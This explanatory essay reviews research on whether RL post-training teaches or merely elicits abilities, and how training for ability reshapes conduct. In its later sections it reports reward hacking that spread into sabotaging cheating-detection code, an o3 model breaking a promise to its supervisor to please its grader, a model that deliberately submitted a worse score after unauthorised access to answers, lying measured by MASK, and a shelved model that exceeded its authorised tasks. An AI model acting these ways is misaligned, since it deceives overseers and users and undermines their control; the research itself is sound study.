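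This is good evidence that reinforcement learning selects and improves methods, but weaker evidence that it can't invent them, because the training lasted at most 1,000 steps and did little to encourage exploration.

### Evidence that training adds abilities

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) is the usual counterexample. According to the summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), prolonged reinforcement learning let the model solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling.

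This needn't contradict Yue and colleagues. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) points out that studies reporting large gains, including *ProRL*, used synthetic tasks that pretraining hardly covers. Mathematics and programming are common in pretraining data, so reinforcement learning may have less to add there. But nobody outside the developer can check what an ordinary model's pretraining data contained. Several teams have therefore built tasks from skills they taught the model themselves.

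#### Combining known skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model functions that change strings of letters. If one function reverses a string and another repeats it, applying both to "cat" gives "tactac". The model learned each function separately, then had to predict the result of applying several in a row without seeing their definitions.

Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them. When the training included pairs of functions, the model learned to combine new pairs and also longer chains than any it had practised on. Next-token training on the same data didn't have this effect. The skill carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, as long as the model already knew the basic operations.

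Yuan and colleagues think this explains the results with many attempts. A 2025 blog post about the paper, also called *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reports that the untrained model nearly caught up on one or two functions when it had enough attempts, but the trained model stayed well ahead on three or more. Yuan and colleagues conclude that "RL only reranks" holds for tasks the base model already does well.

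Other experiments on combining skills have had mixed results:

- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. They did well on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed two together. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked mathematics problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters got 69% right, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Since 40% is far from zero, much of this gain could be reliability.
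- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models playing Countdown mastered calculations that split evenly into two parts before long nested ones. They then solved problems with more numbers, and with arrangements of operations, that they hadn't practised.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried linked problems and got a result that conflicts with the string experiment. Reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from two linked parts to between three and five, but only if supervised fine-tuning had included examples with two. Without those examples, the model made no progress, although it could solve each part separately. This may be because their reinforcement learning started at three parts. A model that has never linked two parts may almost never succeed at three, and so get almost no reward. In the string experiment, the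 model could practise on pairs.

#### The edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested this dependence on difficulty directly. They pretrained small models on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. On problems within the original range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain in pass@128 across the experiments was 42 percentage points.

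A solution counted only if every step was correct, so guessing can't explain the result. It resembles the case of the imaginary model that practises on short proofs and then completes long ones.

#### Shortcuts that weren't in the data

Abdulsalam and colleagues could check where a new method came from because they knew every rule their model had been trained on. They pretrained a small model to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. With the rules "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a", for example, "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. Most test problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within that limit.

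The pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 problems when given 1,024 attempts at each, and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, for instance by turning "bae" straight into "a", and it reused these shortcuts from one problem to the next. The pretraining data contained only single steps, so the model can't have copied the shortcuts from it.

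The comparison with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own successful attempts, helps explain why this worked. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and five failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to repeat the shortcut along with the rest of the successful attempt. GRPO gives each success a weight of 0.75 and each failure −0.25, so the shortcut's total weight is 0.75 − (5 × 0.25) = −0.5, and it becomes less likely. In the experiment, rejection fine-tuning produced many invalid shortcuts, while reinforcement learning kept mostly valid ones.

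It is debatable whether merging two known steps is a new ability. With a larger token limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of these problems by doing the steps separately. But people also count this kind of change as learning. A child who replaces 7 + 7 + 7 with 3 × 7 has learned something, even though both methods give 21. The researchers saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits, although in that case the starting model very occasionally produced the compressed solutions.

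#### Curriculum training

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used the same idea on ordinary mathematics problems. They first gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the edge of its ability. Then they fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near that edge, half of which it had never solved, and ran reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times.

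Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models and three tests, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the five starting models had left unsolved. But the total number unsolved fell only to 350, so the trained models must have missed 38 problems that the starting models had solved. The net gain of 188 is the fairer figure because luck affects both sets of results. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so the starting models would probably have solved some of the 226 if given another 256 attempts.

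It is also hard to credit reinforcement learning with the gain because the teacher's sixty worked solutions, though few, came from outside the model and covered exactly the kinds of problem it found hardest. Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. A DeepSeek model built for reasoning got 0% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt and 16.7% with 256, which suggests that a token limit or the answer format lowered its score. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to finish an answer properly.

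### Which tokens reinforcement learning changes

Zhang and colleagues looked for the parts of a solution that account for the improvement from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its single-attempt score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then tried to get the same gain from the base model by changing how it generated text.

One method, power sampling, uses no information from the trained model. It raises the base model's probability for each whole response to the fourth power and rescales, which makes likely responses more likely. If two responses have probabilities of 60% and 40%, they end up at about 84% and 16%. Power sampling recovered essentially none of the gain on AIME problems. On MATH-500, an easier set of mathematics problems, it recovered between 18% and 27% for three pairs of models.

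This rules out one simple account of RLVR, in which training just makes a model's likely answers even more likely. Training could still work by reweighting answers according to reward. In the earlier example, power sampling would make 408 even rarer, because 398 starts out far more likely. Rewards can make 408 more likely than 398 because they carry information about which answer is right.

Another method generates text with the base model but substitutes some tokens from the trained model. At each position, both models are given the same text so far. If their most likely next tokens differ, the software uses the trained model's token. Otherwise, it samples from the base model as usual. The most likely tokens differed at about 4% of positions, and making the substitution there recovered 90.5% of the gain.

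| Method | Correct with one attempt | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top token wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's token wherever the models differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model typically began its answers with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain. The word contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain is elicitation. The word probably steers the base model towards text in which someone works through a problem carefully.

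The later tokens were harder to imitate. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, so the researchers tried inserting the word by rule. One rule lowered accuracy to 4.5%, and forcing "Wait" after an "Alright" opening lowered it to 0.3%. In the successful solutions they examined, about three quarters of the tokens borrowed from the trained model were ordinary wording changes. Sometimes "Wait" appeared at a crucial moment, as when the base model was about to accept a total and the borrowed word led it to check for double counting.

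Borrowing tokens also avoided the loss at large k. With 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61% of the problems, while the combination solved 67.5%. The combination's lead was statistically significant over the trained model, but not quite over the base model. The trained model's choices apparently helped on problems it couldn't solve by itself, so its own pass@256 understates what training added.

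### Whether choosing the right token is a new ability

The average response was about 6,200 tokens long, so the trained model's 4% amounts to roughly 250 choices per response. The trained model had to process all the preceding text to make each one. The base model's 96% share therefore doesn't show that it needs only a little help.

If a grandmaster watched an amateur play and suggested one move in every 25, the amateur would win many more games while choosing 96% of the moves. We wouldn't say that the amateur had a grandmaster's ability all along, because knowing when a move matters and what to play instead is a large part of being good at chess. By the same reasoning, a base model that can carry out a check but doesn't do so at the right times lacks part of the ability to solve hard problems. Under the conditional analysis, it lacks that ability because it doesn't reliably succeed when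 it tries.

A defender of elicitation could reply that the judgement may be in the base model too, and that the right training would bring it out. Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's confidence helps predict where the trained model will differ from it. But the base model can't easily supply the right token at those positions. Using its top choice there recovered about half the gain, and the trained model was still needed to locate the positions.

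Measuring how much information the judgement takes would help decide between these views. Morris and colleagues trained just 13 parameters for school mathematics, too few to store a separate lesson for each kind of mistake. If a similarly tiny update produced most of the AIME gain, the base model must already have had the judgement in some usable form. Another test would be to train a model on algebra alone and see whether it also chose better tokens in geometry. Broad, immediate improvement would suggest that training switched on a general habit, as with the password-locked models, while slow progress, one subject at a time, would look more like learning.

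### What the starting model contributes

The same training can have opposite effects on different models. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. A researcher who had tested only one of these models could have taken either side of the debate, depending on the model.

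Mid-training is a likely reason for such differences. Zhang, Neubig and Yue describe reports that Qwen models respond to reinforcement learning much better than Llama models, and that Llama models catch up after mid-training on structured reasoning. If so, some of the apparent effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether a developer included worked solutions in earlier training.

Their own experiments show that even a small amount of earlier data can make a difference. They pretrained models mostly on word problems in one setting and varied how many simple problems they included from another. With none or 0.1% from the second setting, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to it. With 1%, the model learned to solve even the hardest problems there. That 1% contained only two-operation problems, so the model learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations mostly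 through reinforcement learning. But 1% of this pretraining run was about 100 million tokens, which is plenty for learning the basics.

They also compared ways to use a fixed amount of computing power after pretraining. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percentage points on the hardest problems. More mid-training helped most on problems slightly beyond the pretraining range, and more reinforcement learning helped most on those far beyond it.

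The word "base" can be misleading here as well. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues started from pretrained models, but for programming they started from models that already had post-training, including one trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. When such a model solves a problem before RLVR, the ability may have come from the earlier post-training. In that case, the finding that RLVR added nothing would be little evidence about whether post-training as a whole adds abilities.

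### What proofs of open problems imply

In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Their combined working time was about a century.

A new proof from a model doesn't show that reinforcement learning added a new skill. The model could have used skills it learned in pretraining, just as a mathematician may prove a new theorem with techniques they have known for years. A new proof does refute the claim that "training only elicits" if that means post-training retrieves finished solutions from the base model, because no pretraining data could have contained a proof that nobody had written. Few researchers hold that view, however.

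Even if reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable, the effect can be large. Suppose a proof takes 10,000 steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete it about once in 10⁴⁴ attempts, which in practice means never. At 99.9%, it would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts, which is feasible for a large group of agents. Better reliability on familiar steps sounds like elicitation, yet it would allow the system to produce a proof that was previously out of reach in practice.

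The system also includes more than the model. Many agents can explore different approaches, keep partial results and discard steps that a checker rejects. Li and Liu call this barrier-crossing discovery, and it makes it hard to tell whether the decisive ability comes from pretraining, reinforcement learning or the search.

A fair test would give the base model the same number of agents, the same tools and the same checker, after just enough fine-tuning to use them. If the base model also found the proof, that would suggest reinforcement learning had mainly saved time. If it failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because a base model can lose track of a long task for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Anyone deciding whether a system is safe to release more urgently needs to know what the whole system can do, and testing the model with a few hundred separate attempts could fail to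 show that.

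## How training for ability changes conduct, and the reverse

A single training run can change both a model's ability and its behaviour, so even an agreed threshold between elicitation and teaching wouldn't let a developer sort training methods into those that affect one and those that affect the other. If a developer rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, the model may become a better programmer. It may also learn to write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs, because that earns the same reward.

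Test results also mix ability and behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a METR evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. A high score from such a model depends on both its programming ability and its readiness to cheat.

### Narrow training with broad effects

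Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the response contains a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were clearly misaligned. In some, the model called for AI to enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions, but still well above zero.

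In a control experiment, the responses contained the same flawed code, but the users had asked for it, for instance to teach a class on security. The model trained on these responses showed almost no misalignment, so the code itself can't have been the cause. It seems to matter that the first set of responses came from someone who was deceiving the user.

A likely explanation is that base models tend to imitate authors. People who secretly put flaws into someone else's code are more likely than most to be malicious in other ways, so fine-tuning on that code may shift the model towards imitating such people in other contexts too. OpenAI researchers found support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of internal activity that was associated with morally questionable characters in the pretraining data and grew stronger in the misaligned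 models. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

The six thousand pieces of code contain no opinions about whether AI should rule people, so the model must have drawn its opinions on this from pretraining. Training on the code elicited them, just as training on poems got a base model to follow instructions. Elicitation can therefore bring out behaviour nobody wants, and a developer who checks only whether the model learned the intended skill won't notice it.

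#### When the narrow training is ordinary training

Developers don't usually train models on sabotage, but reinforcement learning that rewards cheating can have a similar effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

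Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, although the model went on cheating. This fits the control experiment with the security class. The same actions have different effects on a model's behaviour elsewhere, depending on whether they break someone's trust.

Good behaviour may spread as well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The training situations came from fields including health, science and education. OpenAI reports that this improved the models' alignment broadly, including in kinds of situation that the training did not cover.

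That is encouraging, but a model could also do well on the new tests because it has learned what their graders favor. To rule this out, researchers need a situation in which the grader favors a different response from the one the user wants.

### Learning to please the grader

A model that does what the user wants and a model that does what the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues created situations where the two would behave differently by changing what models believed about their graders. Stating a different grading rule in the prompt doesn't help much, because a capable model may recognise the test and respond accordingly.

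They therefore wrote fictional memos, news articles and academic papers, and fine-tuned two copies of a model on them. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader favored list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. Neither style is the right answer, so programming skill shouldn't affect the choice.

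They measured the gap in log-odds, where a rate R becomes ln(R/(1 − R)). On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts about the same as a rise from 95% to 98%. If they had used percentage points, a habit that was already nearly universal would seem not to respond to anything.

The method mostly worked on models that the team had trained to please a known party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four kinds of test. That model had already favoured the grader before this training, which was the least successful of the three.

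#### What happened during o3's training

The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When two of those three conflicted in the documents, how much the models favored one over the other changed comparatively little.

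This makes it less likely that later versions had only become better at absorbing the documents, because the gaps between users and leadership should then have grown too. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a test of promise-keeping, but results on two other evaluations were mixed.

The test of promise-keeping had higher stakes. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

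| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty, so it was clearly able to do so. In one transcript, chosen by the researchers as an example, it recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the automatic tests would fail an honest response, and broke the promise. This comes much closer to meeting both conditions of the Codex definition than the buggy-prompt experiment did.

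The late version of o3 behaves better than the earlier one when it expects a reward for honesty, but worse when it doesn't. A tester who used only the right-hand column would therefore have concluded that more training had made o3 more honest.

Such a model can also misjudge what its grader rewards. OpenAI describes a model that may correctly recognise that it is in an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. By the end of capability training, the model's reasoning about tests was sometimes so elaborate that researchers couldn't tell whether it had concluded it was being tested. The harmful action in this example comes from a mistake, and a model that better predicted what the grader rewards would have looked safer.

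It isn't clear how general the effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes a course project that tried the same experiment on Olmo 3 and did not replicate the effect. Olmo's developers probably gave it much less reinforcement learning than OpenAI gave o3, so it may have had less opportunity to learn about graders. But Olmo's checkpoints are public, so others can repeat this test, whereas only OpenAI and its partners can repeat the one on o3.

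#### Which traits spread

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics to predict which behaviours will become more common. Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction π of a model's attempts, and those attempts have an average advantage of Ā, meaning that their rewards are that far above the group's average after rescaling. Each batch of training then increases the behaviour's weight by

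Δθ = κη × π × Ā

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. If the behaviour earns rewards one standard deviation above the alternatives, Ā is 1 − π. The increase is then proportional to π(1 − π), which is about 0.01 when the behaviour appears in 1% of attempts and 0.25 when it appears in half of them. A rare behaviour therefore spreads slowly at first, then about 25 times as fast.

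This explains how a model can look fine after supervised fine-tuning and behave quite differently after reinforcement learning. The team predicted the changes better from a behaviour's frequency and advantage together than from frequency alone. The equation is also the same for every behaviour, so checking a calculation and flattering a grader both spread if they raise the reward.

Variety in the training tasks affects which behaviours training reinforces. If 1,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced in about ten updates, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards could be reinforced in all 1,000. With a single environment, both could be reinforced in every update.

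Van der Weij and colleagues develop a mathematical framework for such effects in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety can likewise make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it is at the start, and the variety required follows roughly a power law.

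Developers add variety to training because they want models with general abilities. If the prediction is right, the same variety should strengthen the tendency to please the grader along with useful habits such as careful reading and checking one's work. Reward-seeking won't necessarily become dominant, because it may have no advantage over doing the task if graders rarely disagree with users or if thinking about the grader wastes tokens.

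### The alignment tax

Training for better behaviour can also reduce a model's measured ability. Researchers call this reduction the alignment tax, and some also include the extra time and computing power that the training takes. In 2022, OpenAI found that training InstructGPT with RLHF lowered its scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The company made these drops smaller by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning.

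Post-training harmed GPT-4 in a different way, by making its probabilities a worse guide to when it was wrong. Before post-training, they were well calibrated, so answers given a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. On a set of MMLU questions, the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 afterward. Its exam results suggest that its knowledge stayed about the same.

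Calibration is hard to classify as either capability or alignment, because estimating the chance of being right takes skill, but reporting that estimate is behaviour. A probe might show that a post-trained model still computes a good estimate internally and that only its output has changed.

Reasoning models may lose more ability than other models when trained for safety. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. When the training examples had only a short, fixed thought before each refusal, the share of harmful responses fell from about 60% to under 1%, but average accuracy on reasoning tests fell by about 31 percentage points. When the examples contained real reasoning, accuracy fell by only about seven points, but about 31% of responses to harmful requests were still harmful.

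The larger loss probably came from the model skipping its reasoning rather than from a decline in its mathematical ability. It had just trained on hundreds of examples with almost no reasoning, and a model that skips its reasoning will fail at hard problems whether or not it could otherwise solve them. Brief fine-tuning on long answers about history would be a good test of whether the ability remained.

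Behaviour can also inflate a score. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 had separate internal representations for environments that were easier and harder to cheat in. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Part of that lost reward may have come from anticipating the grader, so the drop may overstate how much ability the model lost. In another case, described in the system card for Claude Mythos, a model got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious, so its score didn't reflect its ability or its honesty.

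Training for behaviour sometimes improves ability instead of reducing it. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a much larger GPT-3, and post-training made GPT-4 far better at METR's agent tasks. Whether training for behaviour reduces ability depends on what the test measures, and many tests give higher scores to models that follow instructions.

### Why a model gives a false answer

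If a model gives the wrong birthday for a little-known author, it may never have learned the date. It may have been unsure and guessed, because training rewarded guessing. Or it may have learned the right date and given a different one. Only the third is a lie, but a test that marks answers as right or wrong gives all three the same score.

#### Guesses that pay

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain how most tests reward language models for guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores 0.01 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores nothing. A model trained or selected on such scores does best by always guessing.

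The remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than t. For t = 75%, the penalty is three points. A model that is 80% sure would gain 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure would lose 0.6.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much guessing can vary between models that know about the same amount:

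| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many false answers as the other model. The models differ mostly in behaviour, but good behaviour here also requires some ability. A model that can't tell its knowledge from its guesses can't decline the right questions, however much its developer rewards it for doing so.

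#### Separating beliefs from statements

The MASK benchmark, which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for lies by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise. One case involves the Fyre Festival, a luxury music event of 2017 that turned out to be a fraud. The instructions make the model a public relations assistant for the festival, and someone asks whether customers were scammed. The tester then:

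1. records the model's answer under pressure,
2. asks the same model about the same fact in neutral prompts, several times,
3. treats a consistent neutral answer as the model's belief, and
4. compares the belief with the first answer to measure honesty, and with the truth to measure accuracy.

A model that believes a falsehood and repeats it under pressure counts as honest but inaccurate. If pressure leads it to state the truth instead, it counts as lying. If its answers without pressure disagree with one another, the tester can't say what the model believes.

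Most of the 30 models tested lied in roughly 20% to 60% of cases. None was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, and many of the remaining answers were evasive. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest, which is hard to explain if honesty is only another effect of general ability.

The neutral prompts show only what a model tends to answer, not everything it has stored. Gemma would count as honest about the Volvo bus because it also names BMW under neutral conditions, even though a probe ranked Volvo's bus division first. A model that tailors its answers to its grader might also do so on neutral prompts.

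The lies also don't fit the Codex definition neatly. The company that wrote the instructions wanted the model to protect the festival's reputation, so a model that lied to the person asking the question may have been doing what the company, as its user, preferred. MASK measures honesty, which can conflict with obedience, and many people also call obedience alignment.

### Safety tests that track general ability

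Ren, Basart and colleagues asked in *Safetywashing* (2024) whether common safety benchmarks measure anything separate from capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects. They combined these into a single capability score for each model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. They then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on safety tests.

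For two popular tests of alignment with human preferences, they largely did:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench and capability | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena and capability | 62.1% |
| One capability test and another, on average | 67.5% |
| Mathematics sections of two US college entrance exams | 81.5% |

MT-Bench correlated more strongly with the capability score than the capability tests typically did with each other. Correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same, so a company could improve its "alignment" score just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such a gain as progress in safety "safetywashing", and they recommend reporting how strongly new safety benchmarks correlate with capability.

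This is strong evidence against using Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench to measure alignment. In Chatbot Arena, people choose which of two answers they prefer, and in MT-Bench, a language model makes a similar judgement. Both tests reward knowledge and skill, so they fit the view of alignment as reliability much better than they fit the Codex definition.

Ren and colleagues go further and say that many of the usual distinctions between alignment and capability mark no real difference. The correlations can't establish that, because a third factor could raise both ability and good behaviour, just as age raises both shoe size and arithmetic skill among schoolchildren. Companies that spend the most on pretraining may also spend the most on post-training, for example, which would make ability and good behaviour rise together even if neither affected the other.

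The sample also ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and across such a range bigger models will score higher on nearly any test that requires reading the question. A company choosing between two frontier models needs to know whether behaviour varies among models of similar ability, and a correlation across the whole range is weak evidence about that.

In later results, conduct sometimes improved along with ability and sometimes did not. OpenAI's scores for beneficial traits rose substantially from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and then to GPT-5.5 Thinking. Each model was more capable than the last, but the company was also working on its alignment methods, so the trend can't separate the effects of the two. MASK can, because it measures accuracy and honesty on the same questions, and only accuracy improved with scale. Researchers can also start from the same model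 and change only the training, as in the experiments on insecure code.

As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation with capability does not by itself show that a test measures anything, because scores assigned by coin flip would also be uncorrelated with capability.

### Which research counts as alignment research

Research is hard to label by its effects if a method can change both capabilities and alignment. RLHF makes models more obedient but also better at carrying out tasks. Methods for finding mistakes in a model's work can catch deception and also produce better training data. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, and the model found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Research on the inside of models also serves both alignment and capabilities. Karvonen studied how a model represents chess players' skill, and the same work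 made the model win more games.

Researchers who agree about the effects of training may still disagree about whether those effects are good. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard may see RLHF as harmful because it makes dangerous systems more useful without making their aims safe. Someone more optimistic may value it as a practical way to correct models while they are still weak. A lot of machine learning research, such as work on models that read X-rays, probably has little effect on either the general abilities or the aims of advanced AI.

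One proposal is to classify research by its approach instead. Most machine learning researchers try to improve average performance, while alignment researchers would concentrate on the worst case, such as rare deception that a model attempts only when it expects to get away with it. They would also try to understand the computation that produces a behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. On this view, engineering that improves average performance is the closest to pure capability work, and there is a spectrum between it and alignment research.

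The worst-case criterion is useful because funders can apply it before they know the results. Preferring explanations of a model's internal computation is more debatable, because methods that restrict what an untrustworthy model can do may prevent a lot of harm without explaining how it works.

Ren and colleagues would count a goal as safety research only if progress on it can be empirically separated from general progress in capability. This prevents companies from relabelling ordinary improvements as safety research. But it could exclude work on a serious danger because the only available test correlates with capability. In that case, the sensible response is to build a better test.

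### Capability control as a separate goal

In *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026), Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues treat alignment as dependent on context, since the same chemistry might be appropriate in a classroom and illegal elsewhere. They propose capability control as a separate goal that sets limits for every context. For example, a system should not give detailed guidance on making a pathogen deadlier, no matter who asks or why.

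One reason for the separation is that people exploit context. If a model's refusal depends on the purpose of a request, an attacker can present a harmful request as an educational one. Another is that developers who see control as part of alignment may rely too much on post-training. Siddiqui and colleagues describe three places to apply it:

- in the training data, by filtering out dangerous material;
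- in the model, by training it to refuse or to unlearn a subject;
- in the finished system, by checking inputs, outputs and the use of tools.

They recommend combining filters, training, and checks on the finished system, because each fails in a different way. Filters miss documents, training often suppresses an ability without removing it, and attackers can get around the checks.

"Capability" has a slightly different meaning here, because an output filter counts as capability control even though it leaves the model's own abilities unchanged. The proposal therefore still raises the question of whether an ability is absent or hidden, and Siddiqui and colleagues treat the difference between suppression and removal as critical.

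They also conjecture that capability control causes most of the alignment tax, especially the loss of performance. Their main evidence is that some models refuse harmless requests because of safeguards, not because they are unable to follow instructions. The result with short refusals in *Safety Tax* fits this conjecture.

Any loss of ability probably depends more on the training method than on its goal. OpenAI asked the people who ranked responses for InstructGPT's training to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, yet the model still got worse at translation. Rathi and Radford used data filtering, a form of capability control, to remove medical knowledge from their models with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Developers could test this explanation by training one copy of a model only to follow instructions better and another only to refuse, then comparing how much ability each one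 loses.

### A release decided on conduct

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

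The reported reason was the model's behavior, not that it was too weak to sell or had crossed a threshold for dangerous skills. A safety framework based only on capability thresholds might have allowed its release.

The reported faults could still have different causes. An agent that goes beyond its task may have misunderstood its permissions, or it may have understood them and exceeded them anyway. Clearer instructions might fix a misunderstanding, but an agent that knowingly ignores its limits needs different training or tighter controls. OpenAI would need to know the cause to repair the model, but could delay its release without knowing, because an agent that deletes the wrong files does the same damage either way.
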